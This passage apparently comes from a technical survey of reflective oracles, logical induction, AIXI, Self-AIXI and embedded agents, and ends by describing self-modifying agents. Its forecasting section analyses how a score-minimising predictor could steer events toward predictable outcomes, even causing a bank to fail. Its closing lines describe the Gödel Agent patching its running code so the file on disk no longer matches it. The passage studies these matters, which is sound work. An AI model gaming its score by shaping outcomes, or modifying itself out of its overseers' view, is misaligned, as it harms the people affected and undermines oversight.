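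The proof also covers machines that may run forever. If a machine returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise never halts, its value can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.9, and its answers for thresholds in between can depend on the chosen fixed point. So the oracle doesn't reveal whether a machine halts.

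### Agents that use the oracle

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't play this game while predicting each other perfectly, since one of them could always win by switching.

Fallenstein and colleagues let each player be a machine that makes a single query. Suppose an agent can take action 0 or 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a machine that simulates the world once with each action in place of the agent's output, and then returns 1 with probability

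(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

Averaged over all simulations, the probability that E returns 1 is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent takes the action O(E, ½). For example, if action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle then returns 0, and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions can compare them in pairs.

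In matching pennies, suppose the players choose heads (action 1) with probabilities a and b. E then returns 1 with probability b for the first player and 1 − a for the second. A reflective oracle can satisfy both queries only if a and b are both ½. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

In general, an oracle is reflective on these agents' queries if and only if its answers form a Nash equilibrium. For every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. An opponent here is part of the program that describes the world, whereas game theorists normally list the players separately from the rest of the situation. Each agent's text refers to the others', which the recursion theorem allows, and every agent halts because it makes only one query.

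Two of these agents defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas two FairBots cooperate. When each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3, taking the dollar leaves a player $1 better off whatever the other does. If a utility of 1 stands for $4, the highest possible payoff, E returns 1 for "take the dollar" with probability 0.625. The oracle's output therefore leads both agents to take the dollar. This happens even if they are identical, because each simulation changes only one agent's action.

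### Computing the answers

An algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can also find the oracle's answers to a finite set of queries. The set must contain every query that its machines can make, and there must be a limit B on the number of queries each machine makes in one run. Fallenstein and colleagues convert n such queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two strategies.

The machine with outputs 0.3 and 0.9 has n = 1 and B = 1, which gives three players. The main player's probability of choosing strategy 1 represents x. Strategy 0 gives this player the threshold, 0.5. Strategy 1 gives 0.9 if a second player, the copier, chooses 0, and 0.3 if the copier chooses 1. If the copier also chooses 1 with probability x, strategy 1 gives 0.9 − 0.6x on average, so the main player is willing to mix the two strategies only when x = ⅔.

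A third player keeps the copier's probability of choosing 1 equal to the main player's. The copier wins by matching the third player. The third player wins by choosing 0 when the main player chooses 0 and the copier chooses 1, or by choosing 1 when the main player chooses 1 and the copier chooses 0. If the copier chose 1 more often than the main player, the third player would do best by choosing 0, and the copier would switch to 0 to match. The reverse would happen if the copier chose 1 less often. A machine that makes several queries needs several copiers, because the answers to its queries must be independent.

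The computation this method requires grows quickly. Ten queries by machines that each make up to three queries give 70 players and about 10²¹ combinations of choices. In general, computing an equilibrium is as hard as computing a Brouwer fixed point, and the known general methods can take exponential time.

No program that always halts can correctly answer every query about what machines will do, even if it can toss coins. A machine could calculate which answer the program is more likely to give about that machine, and then do the opposite of what that answer predicts.

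Some reflective oracles are limit computable. A program can produce a sequence of guesses for each answer that converges to the right value, although nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. At stage k, the program lists the possible sets of answers to the first k queries, with probabilities rounded to k binary places. It discards any set that it can show within k steps to violate the definition of a reflective oracle, and keeps the first remaining set in a fixed order. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps, so the program revises each rounded answer only finitely often.

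Stage 10 has about 10³⁰ sets of answers to consider. No computable rule can give the stage at which an answer has settled, because a program could then compute the oracle by running to that stage and stopping. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct limit-computable beliefs for agents that learn about one another.

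### More than one self-consistent forecast

A machine M that queries O(M, ½) and returns the answer unchanged returns 1 with the same probability x as the oracle. The definition requires x to be 1 if it is above ½ and 0 if it is below ½, but also allows x to be exactly ½. The definition gives no reason to prefer any of these three values.

The same freedom lets the oracle determine which equilibrium agents reach when game theory allows several. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. If they use the same reflective oracle, its answers might send both to the left, and each driver can rely on that. If they use different reflective oracles, one driver could keep left and the other right, and they would crash even though each oracle is consistent.

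When forecasts influence events, a forecaster who chooses between fixed points is also choosing what happens. Suppose depositors withdraw their money if a forecaster rates a bank as more than 30% likely to fail. The bank fails with probability 90% if they withdraw and 5% if they don't. The table shows the three self-consistent outcomes. In the middle one, the forecast is exactly 30% and the depositors withdraw with probability 29%. The last column gives the average penalty under the logarithmic score, a common rule in which the penalty is −ln q if the forecaster gave probability q to what happened.

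| depositors withdraw with probability | bank fails with probability | average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 0.29 | 30% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.33 |

A forecaster that minimises its penalty would choose 5%, which also happens to be best for the bank. But if withdrawals made failure 99% likely, the penalty for forecasting failure would fall to 0.06. The same forecaster would then cause the bank to fail, because the score rewards predictable outcomes whether or not they are good.

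A scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect the outcome can give its best score to a false forecast when they do. Suppose concert tickets sell out with probability 0.2 + 0.5x when the forecaster announces probability x. Announcing 0.4 is correct, and the average squared error is 0.24. Announcing 0 makes the true probability 0.2, so the forecast is wrong, but the average squared error is only 0.2.

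Some ways of training a forecaster do not create this incentive. One simple procedure starts with some probability of withdrawal and observes how often the bank fails. It then raises the probability slightly if the failure rate is above 30% and lowers it slightly if the rate is below 30%. If the probability starts at ½, the bank fails 47.5% of the time, so the procedure raises the probability until it reaches 1. If it starts below 0.29, it ends at 0. The starting point determines the result, and the procedure never compares the scores of the two outcomes.

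If a learned predictor looks for self-consistent forecasts in many different situations, training could favour internal methods that choose predictable outcomes, because these methods would have lower average penalties. This requires the penalties to include the effects of the predictor's own forecasts, so training only on events it couldn't influence would not favour one fixed point over another. The strength of the effect is uncertain, but anyone who cares which outcome occurs should specify how to choose between fixed points instead of leaving it to the score.

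### A space of agents with every possible policy

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant asked whether some topological space X has a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. Each point of X can stand for an agent, and each function for a policy that gives the probability of cooperating with any other agent. The question is then whether a space of agents can exist in which every continuous policy belongs to some agent.

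Such a space would give one of Lawvere's complete tables, with agents as the labels and probabilities as the entries. Lawvere's theorem would then imply that every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem already guarantees these fixed points, so the problem is to find a table that would explain them. Researchers therefore call it the converse Lawvere problem.

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Eisenstat, 2017) answers a version of the question in which agents are numbered programs that can query a reflective oracle O. The permitted policies are those that such a program can carry out, rather than those that are continuous. Some of the programs never halt, so the main step is to turn each one into a program that always returns an answer with the right probabilities.

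Eisenstat does this by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The new program queries the threshold 0.5 and gets the answer 0. It then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to return 0 or continue with the interval from 0 to 0.5. If it continues, it queries 0.25, gets the answer 1, and tosses a coin to decide whether to return 1 or continue with the interval from 0.25 to 0.5. After two rounds it has returned 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.25. Further rounds bring the total probability of returning 1 to exactly 0.3. The new program makes two queries on average and halts with probability 1, even if the original program never halts.

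The resulting table contains every permitted policy, and a program with access to O can sample its entries with the right probabilities. The proof that no always-halting language can contain its own universal program does not rule this out. That proof relies on an entry that would have to equal 1 minus itself, which is impossible if every entry is 0 or 1 but possible here because an entry can be ½.

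Eisenstat also derives Brouwer's theorem from this table, but acknowledges that the derivation is circular, since the existence of reflective oracles depends on Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. He also solves a harder version of the problem, showing that for any computable way of assigning a policy to each agent, some agent already has the policy assigned to it. For example, if we assign each agent n the policy "cooperate with k with the same probability that k cooperates with n", then some agent treats every other agent exactly as that agent treats it, which is what FairBot tries to do by proof. The condition doesn't determine how this agent treats itself, because any probability equals itself.

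Eisenstat left the original topological question open. No curve, surface or higher-dimensional manifold has the required property, nor does any union of countably many of them. McCallum argues that no space has it, but his proof has a gap. It relies on a continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point, taken from a restricted mathematical universe in which Brouwer's theorem fails. The theorem can fail there for a square, but the axioms that hold in this universe are enough to prove the intermediate value theorem, which gives every such map of the interval a fixed point. The original question therefore still appears to be open.

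McCallum's positive result uses two topologies on the set of all strings of 0s and 1s whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. He admits that this space may be too large for practical applications. Higuchi notes that the result also needs a condition connecting the two topologies, which doesn't follow from the existence of a continuous map onto the policies.

Bauer and Hanson built a universe in which the real numbers are countable, using an idea close to Eisenstat's. Joseph Miller had constructed a sequence of numbers from 0 to 1 whose n-th number is whatever program n computes from the sequence. If program n computes 1 minus the n-th number, for instance, the n-th number must be ½. The rule applies only to programs whose result doesn't depend on how the numbers are written. A program that returns a number's first binary digit doesn't qualify, since ½ can be written as 0.1000… or 0.0111….

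### Logical induction

A reflective oracle's answers about the machines that query it are exactly right, but no program can compute all of them. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published *Logical Induction*, which describes a computable system whose predictions about itself become accurate over time. The system assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, including statements about what a program will output and about the system's own future probabilities.

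The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 corresponds to a probability of 70%. Each day a theorem prover publishes new results, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any program that chooses its trades in polynomial time, in amounts that depend continuously on the prices. Its possible gains and losses are those under any assignment of truth values that the published results still allow. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The system is a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

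To set one day's prices, the system combines all the trades into a single set of orders that depends continuously on the prices. It then defines a map that raises each price by the number of shares ordered and lowers it by the number offered for sale, keeping the price in the range from 0 to 1. This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

At the fixed point, each price stays the same because buy and sell orders balance, because traders want to buy more than they sell but the price is already $1, or because they want to sell more than they buy but the price is already $0. A share bought for $1 can't make a profit, and neither can one sold for $0, so the traders as a group can't gain, whichever statements are true.

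A computer can't always find the exact fixed point, so the system searches for rational-number prices at which the combined traders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 over all days. The system limits how much each trader can lose and gives each one a share of the combined orders. If any single trader could make unlimited gains, the combined traders could too. Their gains never exceed $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

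The market can also price a statement that works like the liar machine, such as "today's price for this statement is below $0.50". A trader would profit by buying at any price below $0.50 and selling at any other price, but its orders would then jump at $0.50, which is not permitted. A permitted trader might buy one share at prices up to $0.49, sell one at $0.51 or more, and change its order gradually in between. If it is the only trader, the price settles at $0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the market prices a new statement of this kind each day, the prices approach $0.50. Once the day's price is fixed, anyone can check whether that day's statement is true, and its price on later days moves towards $0 or $1.

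The system also provably learns its own current probabilities to any desired accuracy, except that it can remain unsure whether a probability is just above or just below a given value. Its current probability for a statement approaches the average probability it expects to give that statement at a chosen future date. If a share cost $0.70 today but the system expected the price to average $0.90 next month, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. The system may therefore expect its probability to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

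The system also trusts its future probabilities. On the supposition that its future probability for a statement will be above 90%, its present probability for that statement is at least about 90%. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding principle for proofs, but logical induction avoids the problem because its trust is only approximate. Future probabilities close to 90% partly satisfy the condition, so there is no abrupt switch from "no" to "yes" at the threshold.

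All of these results are about the long run and give no date by which the beliefs will be accurate. The search for prices is also very slow, because 20 statements priced in whole cents have about 10⁴⁰ combinations of prices to consider. Some statements also have more than one self-consistent price. For example, "today's price for this statement is at least $0.50" is true if the price is $1 and false if it is $0, so both prices are correct. The system's search order can determine which one it finds.

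## Learning a model of the world that includes oneself

An agent without its source code can learn a self-model from its own past behaviour. An ideal agent of this kind would consider every possible world and learn from experience which one it lives in. Since the agent is part of that world, one of the possibilities has to describe the agent itself, which the standard theory of ideal learning doesn't allow.

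### AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses

In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal learning agent. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every environment that a program can describe. Each environment has a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. If K is 20 for one environment and 30 for another, the first starts with 1,024 times the weight of the second. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each percept. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose optimally at every later step.

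AIXI's prediction method comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. If the real environment has positive prior weight, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, AIXI's predictions of what follows the actions it takes converge to the correct ones with probability 1. For an environment with a 20-bit program, the expected total prediction loss from not knowing the environment in advance is at most 20 bits, however long AIXI runs.

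AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. Such estimates aren't enough to compute AIXI's own decisions, because when the estimated rewards of two actions are both still rising, there is no general way to tell which will end up higher. AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include its own behaviour or any environment that contains a second AIXI. In a game between two AIXIs, neither has a "grain of truth", meaning that neither assigns positive prior probability to the environment it actually faces.

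No computable predictor could replace AIXI's, because a program can run any such predictor and always output the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the problem remains even if both the hypotheses and the predictor can use an ordinary oracle, one whose answers are never random. The best predictor for the enlarged set of hypotheses still can't be computed with that oracle.

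AIXI has no self-model, because its hypotheses cover only the environment and it treats its future actions as free choices. Hutter suggested in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that an agent could instead treat its actions as random variables and predict them along with its percepts.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions. It has one set of weights for environments, which it updates on percepts, and another for policies, which it updates on its own past actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. For each available action, Self-AIXI calculates the total reward it expects from taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest total.

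The agent looks only one step ahead, but its effective planning horizon gradually grows as its self-model learns. Once the self-model has learned that the agent improves on its predicted behaviour by one step, the predictions include that improvement. Improving on these new predictions by another step amounts to planning two steps ahead, and repeating the process extends this to three steps and beyond.

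Suppose every Monday an agent can either take $1 or start a job. If it starts the job, on Tuesday it can finish and earn $4 or abandon the job and earn nothing. If its self-model gives a 30% probability that it would finish, starting is worth $1.20, so it starts. On Tuesday it finishes, because $4 is better than nothing, and the self-model's estimate rises. But if the estimate begins at 20%, starting seems worth only $0.80, so the agent takes the dollar every week and may never find out that it would have finished. AIXI would start the job immediately, because it assumes that it will choose well on Tuesday.

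Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that the self-model has a grain of truth, meaning that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. They didn't construct a set of policies with this property. Another is that relying on the self-model instead of planning optimally doesn't lose the agent much more reward after an action it avoids than after the actions it normally takes. The agent with the 20% estimate violates this second assumption. Counting only the current week, relying on the self-model loses it $3.20 if it has started the job and nothing if it has taken the dollar.

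Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses satisfy this second assumption. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, disproved the conjecture by constructing a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never approaches the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. Their example uses a simplicity prior like AIXI's, with a specially chosen programming language for measuring simplicity. Planning any fixed number of steps ahead doesn't prevent such failures.

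An agent can avoid the problem by planning further ahead as it gets older; in the job example, planning two steps ahead is enough. It can also experiment by occasionally acting at random. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) makes Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability ε at each step, and proves that its performance then comes within about ε of the best possible, without the unjustified assumptions of the original proof. An agent that chooses at random on 2% of Mondays starts the job about once in a hundred weeks, which is enough for its self-model to improve.

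### Several learners

Two agents that learn about each other may each need a hypothesis that describes the other's learning. In matching pennies, suppose each player assumes that the other tosses a coin with some fixed bias, so each counts the other's past choices and responds to the more frequent one. Both assumptions are wrong because both players are reacting to counts, and neither has a hypothesis that describes this. If we add "my opponent is counting" to the first player's hypotheses, that player learns to outguess the second. But the first player is then following a new policy, which the second player has no hypothesis for. Each addition changes how one player plays, so the other player's hypotheses become incomplete again.

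The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of hypotheses that contains the agents that learn and plan with it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 why such a set would be useful. Suppose Bayesian players in a repeated game know their own payoffs, see every action, and have a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. Then they eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

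Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem in 2016 with reflective oracles, which answer correctly even about programs that query them. Their hypotheses are all the programs with access to one such oracle. A program of this kind can combine the hypotheses into a weighted prediction, and another can plan with that prediction by querying the oracle about which action is better. The ideal learner is therefore one of its own hypotheses, as are learners with different priors that use the same oracle.

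These learners come to predict one another correctly, but they don't always act well, because they can predict what happens without learning much about actions that nobody tries. Leike and colleagues obtained approximate Nash equilibria in unknown games by adding Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, which gives its self-model the grain of truth that Catt and colleagues had assumed.

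### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about other agents' policies by learning about its own, even if those agents are copies of it. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by making each hypothesis a universe, which generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts and therefore describes both the agent and everything around it.

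Let ρ be the weighted mixture of these universes and h the history so far. Then ρ(a | h) is the agent's self-model, the probability that it will take action a next. The probability of percept e after that action is ρ(e | h, a). To calculate this, the agent updates its weights as if it had seen itself take action a. The action can affect the percept within each universe, and it is also evidence about which universe is real. The agent picks the action with the best consequences by this calculation, so it acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in.

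How much an agent's action reveals about the rest of the world depends on the prior. Suppose the agent and its opponent each have policy A or policy B, and all four combinations are equally likely. Knowing the agent's policy then doesn't help predict the opponent's. If the two matching combinations instead have probability 45% each and the others 5% each, learning one policy makes the other fairly predictable. Compared with the first prior, which keeps beliefs about the two policies separate, this linked prior lowers the limit on total prediction loss by 0.85 bits when the policies match and raises it by 2.3 bits when they don't. Meulemans and colleagues show that linked beliefs never predict worse on average than separate ones when universes are weighted by the prior itself, so the advantage depends on the prior being reasonable.

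They also prove that every simplicity prior links the agent to its surroundings to some degree. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent, it takes little more to describe a universe with two copies of it, but about 2,000 bits to describe a universe with two unrelated agents of that size.

### A predictor that its own hypotheses can query

The program for a universe containing an agent that plans with ρ must have access to ρ. Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, an agent that predicts actions and percepts together but uses ordinary programs as its hypotheses. These hypotheses again don't include the agent's own behaviour, and it fails to learn from some sequences of actions and percepts.

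Reflective oracles can supply the missing access here too. Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a weighted mixture ρ of programs that can query ρ. A query tests whether ρ(b | h), the probability that the next bit after history h is b, is above a threshold p. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only if ρ(b | h) equals p.

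Ten queries, each halving the remaining interval, are enough to find a probability to within 0.001. The definition is circular, since the programs' behaviour and the answers depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists for every suitable prior, but it isn't clear whether there is only one.

The inductor ignores programs that run forever without output, whereas a reflective oracle can arbitrarily assign their missing probability to output 0 or output 1. In exchange, all agents must use the same prior, and for each output bit, a program must set a limit on its queries before making any. Agents therefore can't plan over an infinite future, but they can plan further ahead and more precisely as time goes on.

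Meulemans and colleagues call the long-run outcome a subjective embedded equilibrium. This means that each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs, when it counts its actions as evidence, and that each agent's predictions match what happens. In a repeated game in which everyone sees all the actions, ideal planners with a grain of truth eventually come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. If their priors treat the agents as unrelated, the planners approach ordinary Nash play, as in Kalai and Lehrer's result. If the agents see different parts of the world, their private histories can also be correlated, and the definition has to allow for this.

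### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Counting one's action as evidence matters most in a game against a copy of oneself. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs:

| | twin cooperates | twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| agent defects | 3 | 1 |

An agent that is certain that it faces an exact copy expects 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, because the copy will do the same. Against an unrelated opponent, defecting earns one point more whatever the opponent does. If the agent gives probability α to facing a copy, cooperating is therefore better by α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1 points. With these payoffs, it should cooperate if α is above ½.

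Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated version in which two identical agents don't know that they are identical and care only about the current round. Each agent considers two possibilities: the opponent is a copy, or it has a policy drawn independently from the same prior. Suppose that α, the probability each agent assigns to facing a copy, starts at 10%, and that the prior assigns 2% to the policy of always defecting. Suppose also that half of the remaining policies stop defecting in each round. Both agents start by defecting. Each time their actions match, α rises, because a copy always matches and an independent opponent often doesn't.

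| round | chance that an independent opponent would have defected so far | probability of a copy | choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | defect |
| 2 | 51% | 18% | defect |
| 3 | 27% | 30% | defect |
| 4 | 14% | 44% | defect |
| 5 | 8% | 58% | cooperate |

From the fifth round on, both agents cooperate, and the probability of a copy keeps rising. If α starts at 1%, it never exceeds 34%, and they defect forever. Both results are subjective embedded equilibria, so which one the agents reach depends on the prior.

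The simplicity prior keeps α from being negligible, because "the same program again" takes only a few bits to specify, but it doesn't bring α close to 1. Most of the confidence has to come from matching rounds, as in the table. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α because a universe with two copies is much shorter to describe. This seems too quick, because the weights of the alternatives add up. Each universe with an unrelated 1,000-bit opponent has a tiny weight, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible opponents of that length.

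Unlike FairBot, these agents can cooperate without reading each other's code or finding a proof. The earlier agents that used a reflective oracle defected even against identical copies, because each compared its own actions while holding the other agent's action fixed.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist objects that the agent's choice has no effect on its twin. Defecting earns one point more whatever the twin does. On this view, cooperating because it would be good news about the twin is like avoiding the doctor because people who see doctors are more often ill. A causal agent would still learn from its percepts which universe it is in, but it wouldn't update on an action it is only considering.

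Meulemans and colleagues reply that the causal calculation treats the action as an intervention from outside the universe. This is right for an agent that is separate from what it models. An embedded agent's deliberation takes place inside the universe, and they argue that such an agent predicts less accurately and chooses worse if it ignores what its resulting action reveals.

Accurate prediction doesn't settle the disagreement, because the two sides differ about which comparison should guide the choice even when they agree about what will happen. A causal agent, for example, can correctly predict that it and its twin will both defect. Twins that count their choices as evidence get 2 points each and causal twins get 1, but a causal theorist can answer that either cooperating twin would have got 3 by defecting alone. The case for the evidential rule is strongest for a programmer who will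 run many copies of one agent, because the programmer's choice of rule does cause what all the copies do.

A learning agent's behaviour doesn't always reveal which decision theory it follows. Meulemans and colleagues describe a causal learner whose hypotheses include an environment that copies its actions. After enough rounds in which the players' actions match, this agent also cooperates, but only because it wrongly concludes that its cooperation makes the other player cooperate. Self-AIXI is hard to classify too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that one definition of its expected reward would make it a kind of causal decision theorist for a single step.

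### Actions the agent is nearly certain not to take

As the twins settle into cooperation, the probability of defection in their self-models falls close to zero. To see that cooperating is best, they still have to know what would happen if they defected, which depends on which unlikely event would explain the defection. The table compares two such explanations, each with a probability of 1%.

| why the agent might defect | chance that the twin cooperates if the agent defects | value of cooperating | value of defecting |
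|---|---|---|---|
| the program that both run chooses to defect | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| a random error affects one agent independently of the other | 99% | 1.98 | 2.98 |

The twins should go on cooperating if the shared program is the explanation, but each should defect if the explanation is independent errors. Both explanations remain possible as the 1% shrinks towards zero, and in that limit the twins always cooperate under either one, so observing cooperation isn't enough to distinguish them. At exactly zero, the conditional probability isn't defined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require ρ to give every history a positive probability, and define the limiting case by a sequence of such models, though different sequences can give different answers. To define a version of the equilibrium that doesn't depend on private beliefs, they have to specify a common distribution over universes for everyone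 to use after an unexpected action.

The agent with a spurious proof in the $5 and $10 problem had a similar difficulty, since it relied on a statement about an action, and the statement was true only because the agent didn't take that action. An embedded agent that is uncertain about its own policy can consider what follows from each action without contradiction, but its answers can still be wrong.

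Meulemans and colleagues prove that in general environments, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, forms a subjective embedded equilibrium with some set of beliefs. Each agent only has to believe that any other action would lead to disaster, and since it never deviates, it never discovers the mistake. The same is true of ordinary agents with separate beliefs, but an embedded agent can also go wrong by believing that being willing to deviate would itself be evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

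Exploration can correct such beliefs, as it did in the job example, but an agent that tries everything may eventually disable itself permanently. Theorems about long-run optimal behaviour don't rule this out, because every policy is equally good once the agent can no longer affect anything.

### Learning part of a model

A universal predictor converges to the truth if its hypotheses include the whole process that generates its data. Often only part of that process follows a rule that a program could express. Kusum considers a sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits may come from anywhere, including an adversary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had earlier shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this simple rule. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits, so that the probability it gave to the correct even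 bit repeatedly fell well short of 1. A rescaled version, whose probabilities always add up to 1, learns such rules.

A predictor built with a reflective oracle learns the even bits too. Kusum's proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd ones. This hypothesis is a program that queries the predictor, and with a reflective oracle it is one of the predictor's own hypotheses. The predictor therefore can't do much worse than this hypothesis. Both make the same forecasts on the odd bits, so any difference in their performance comes from the even bits.

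The allowed difference is the length of the rule in bits plus a constant that depends on the coding. If the total is 30 bits, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of ½ or less at most 30 times, because each such forecast uses up at least one bit of the total. It can give a probability of 90% or less at most 197 times. After that, it always gives the correct even bit a probability above 90%.

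Kusum proves a similar result for rules that give only a range, such as "the probability of a 1 is between 20% and 40% here". In every process that satisfies the rule, the forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1. With the same 30 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 10 percentage points is at most about 1,040. Rules that give exact probabilities for some of the bits are a special case. Whether the rescaled version of ordinary Solomonoff induction can learn all of these is an open question.

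These results apply to self-models if the selected bits encode an agent's actions and the other bits encode its percepts. The predictor would then learn a fixed policy that a program can compute, even if it couldn't predict the rest of the world's behaviour. The convergence also holds for rules that use the oracle, so it covers policies as complex as those of the ideal planners.

The forecasts are also well calibrated on every sequence, whatever its source. Suppose we collect the forecasts between 65% and 75%, with less weight on those near the ends of the range. If their total weight grows without limit, the difference between their average and the share of 1s that followed approaches zero. Calibration is a weak requirement, though, since a forecaster can meet it by always predicting the long-run share of 1s.

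Kusum also proves that the forecasts of at least one optimal predictor contain enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis in its class. It is unknown whether this is true of the standard optimal predictor.

### A world model with a pointer to itself

A programmer can also give an agent an explicit picture of itself inside its picture of the world. A pointer avoids the regress of pictures within pictures:

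```python
world = {'road': 'clear', 'driver': {'car': 'red'}}
world['driver']['beliefs'] = world
print(world['driver']['beliefs']['driver']['beliefs']['road'])
```

This prints `clear`. The second line stores a reference to `world`, not a copy, so the model stays small even though a program can follow the reference any number of times. If the road becomes jammed, all the levels change together, so this self-description can't go out of date the way a stored copy can.

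For the same reason, the model can't represent a driver who is mistaken. The driver in the model believes whatever the model contains. A second driver with different beliefs needs a separate model, which may point back to the first. The pointer also leaves out how the driver turns beliefs into actions, so predicting the driver's behaviour requires a description of the decision procedure as well.

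A pointer solves the storage problem but not always the calculation problem. In the earlier traffic example, the probability of a jam was 0.8 − 0.6x, where x was the forecast. If x is a pointer to that same probability, a program that follows the pointer never finishes. Lazy expansion, which works out a level only when a question requires it, can give the colour of the car but not this forecast, which depends on every level.

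The program can stop after a fixed number of levels and use a guess for the rest. This amounts to iterating the forecast, so it works for the traffic example but fails when iteration doesn't converge. Reflective oracles and inductors give self-consistent answers for whole classes of programs.

A compressed self-model replaces the nested beliefs with a summary, such as "this driver takes the motorway on nine days out of ten". The summary takes little computation to use and contains no loop, but it becomes wrong if the driver reads it and changes route. Meulemans and colleagues compare their inductor to a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. The network has learned what such interactions usually lead to, so it returns an answer without simulating the agents. Reasoning explicitly through a few levels of "I think that you think" gives the network no new information,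 but the extra computation may improve an imperfect answer.

### What the theory leaves out

No computer can run the universal agents exactly, and any practical version probably lacks the grain of truth that the theorems require. Meulemans and colleagues regard it as an open question whether predictions then get slightly worse or fail badly. The theory also assumes exact Bayesian updating, which is usually far too slow, and most of the guarantees put no limit on how long an agent takes to start behaving well. Simplicity depends on the programming language, and the counterexample to Self-AIXI shows that a bad choice of language can do lasting harm.

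Agents can predict one another consistently only if they share an oracle. The oracle's answers already determine what they will expect of each other, so they never have to reach agreement through experience alone. Real agents built by different people would have no such shared source of answers.

The agent is also still partly separate from its world. It receives a history already divided into its actions and percepts, with the rewards marked. A physical system might first have to find out which events are its actions. The environment waits for as long as the agent takes to calculate. The theorems assume that the agent keeps the same decision procedure forever, so they don't cover an agent that the world can damage or that edits its own code.

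## How far present AI systems can read, model and predict themselves

Most current AI agents consist of a language model and an ordinary program. The model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The program around the model, called a scaffold or harness, writes the prompts, runs the commands the model requests and returns the results. An agent can read and edit its scaffold like any other code, but it usually has no access to its weights. Except in some simple cases, a current model also seems to predict its own behaviour no better than other models can predict it.

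### Agents that rewrite their own program

Several research groups have built agents that edit their own scaffold, and have named many of them after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. These agents test an edit by running the edited version on a set of tasks and looking at its score, whereas Schmidhuber's design requires a proof that the edit is an improvement.

The Gödel Agent has a main function that ends by calling itself. In each call, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent reads its current algorithm, measures its performance, and has the language model write changes to the code. It installs the changes by monkey patching, which means replacing functions in memory while the program runs, so the file on disk no longer matches the running program.

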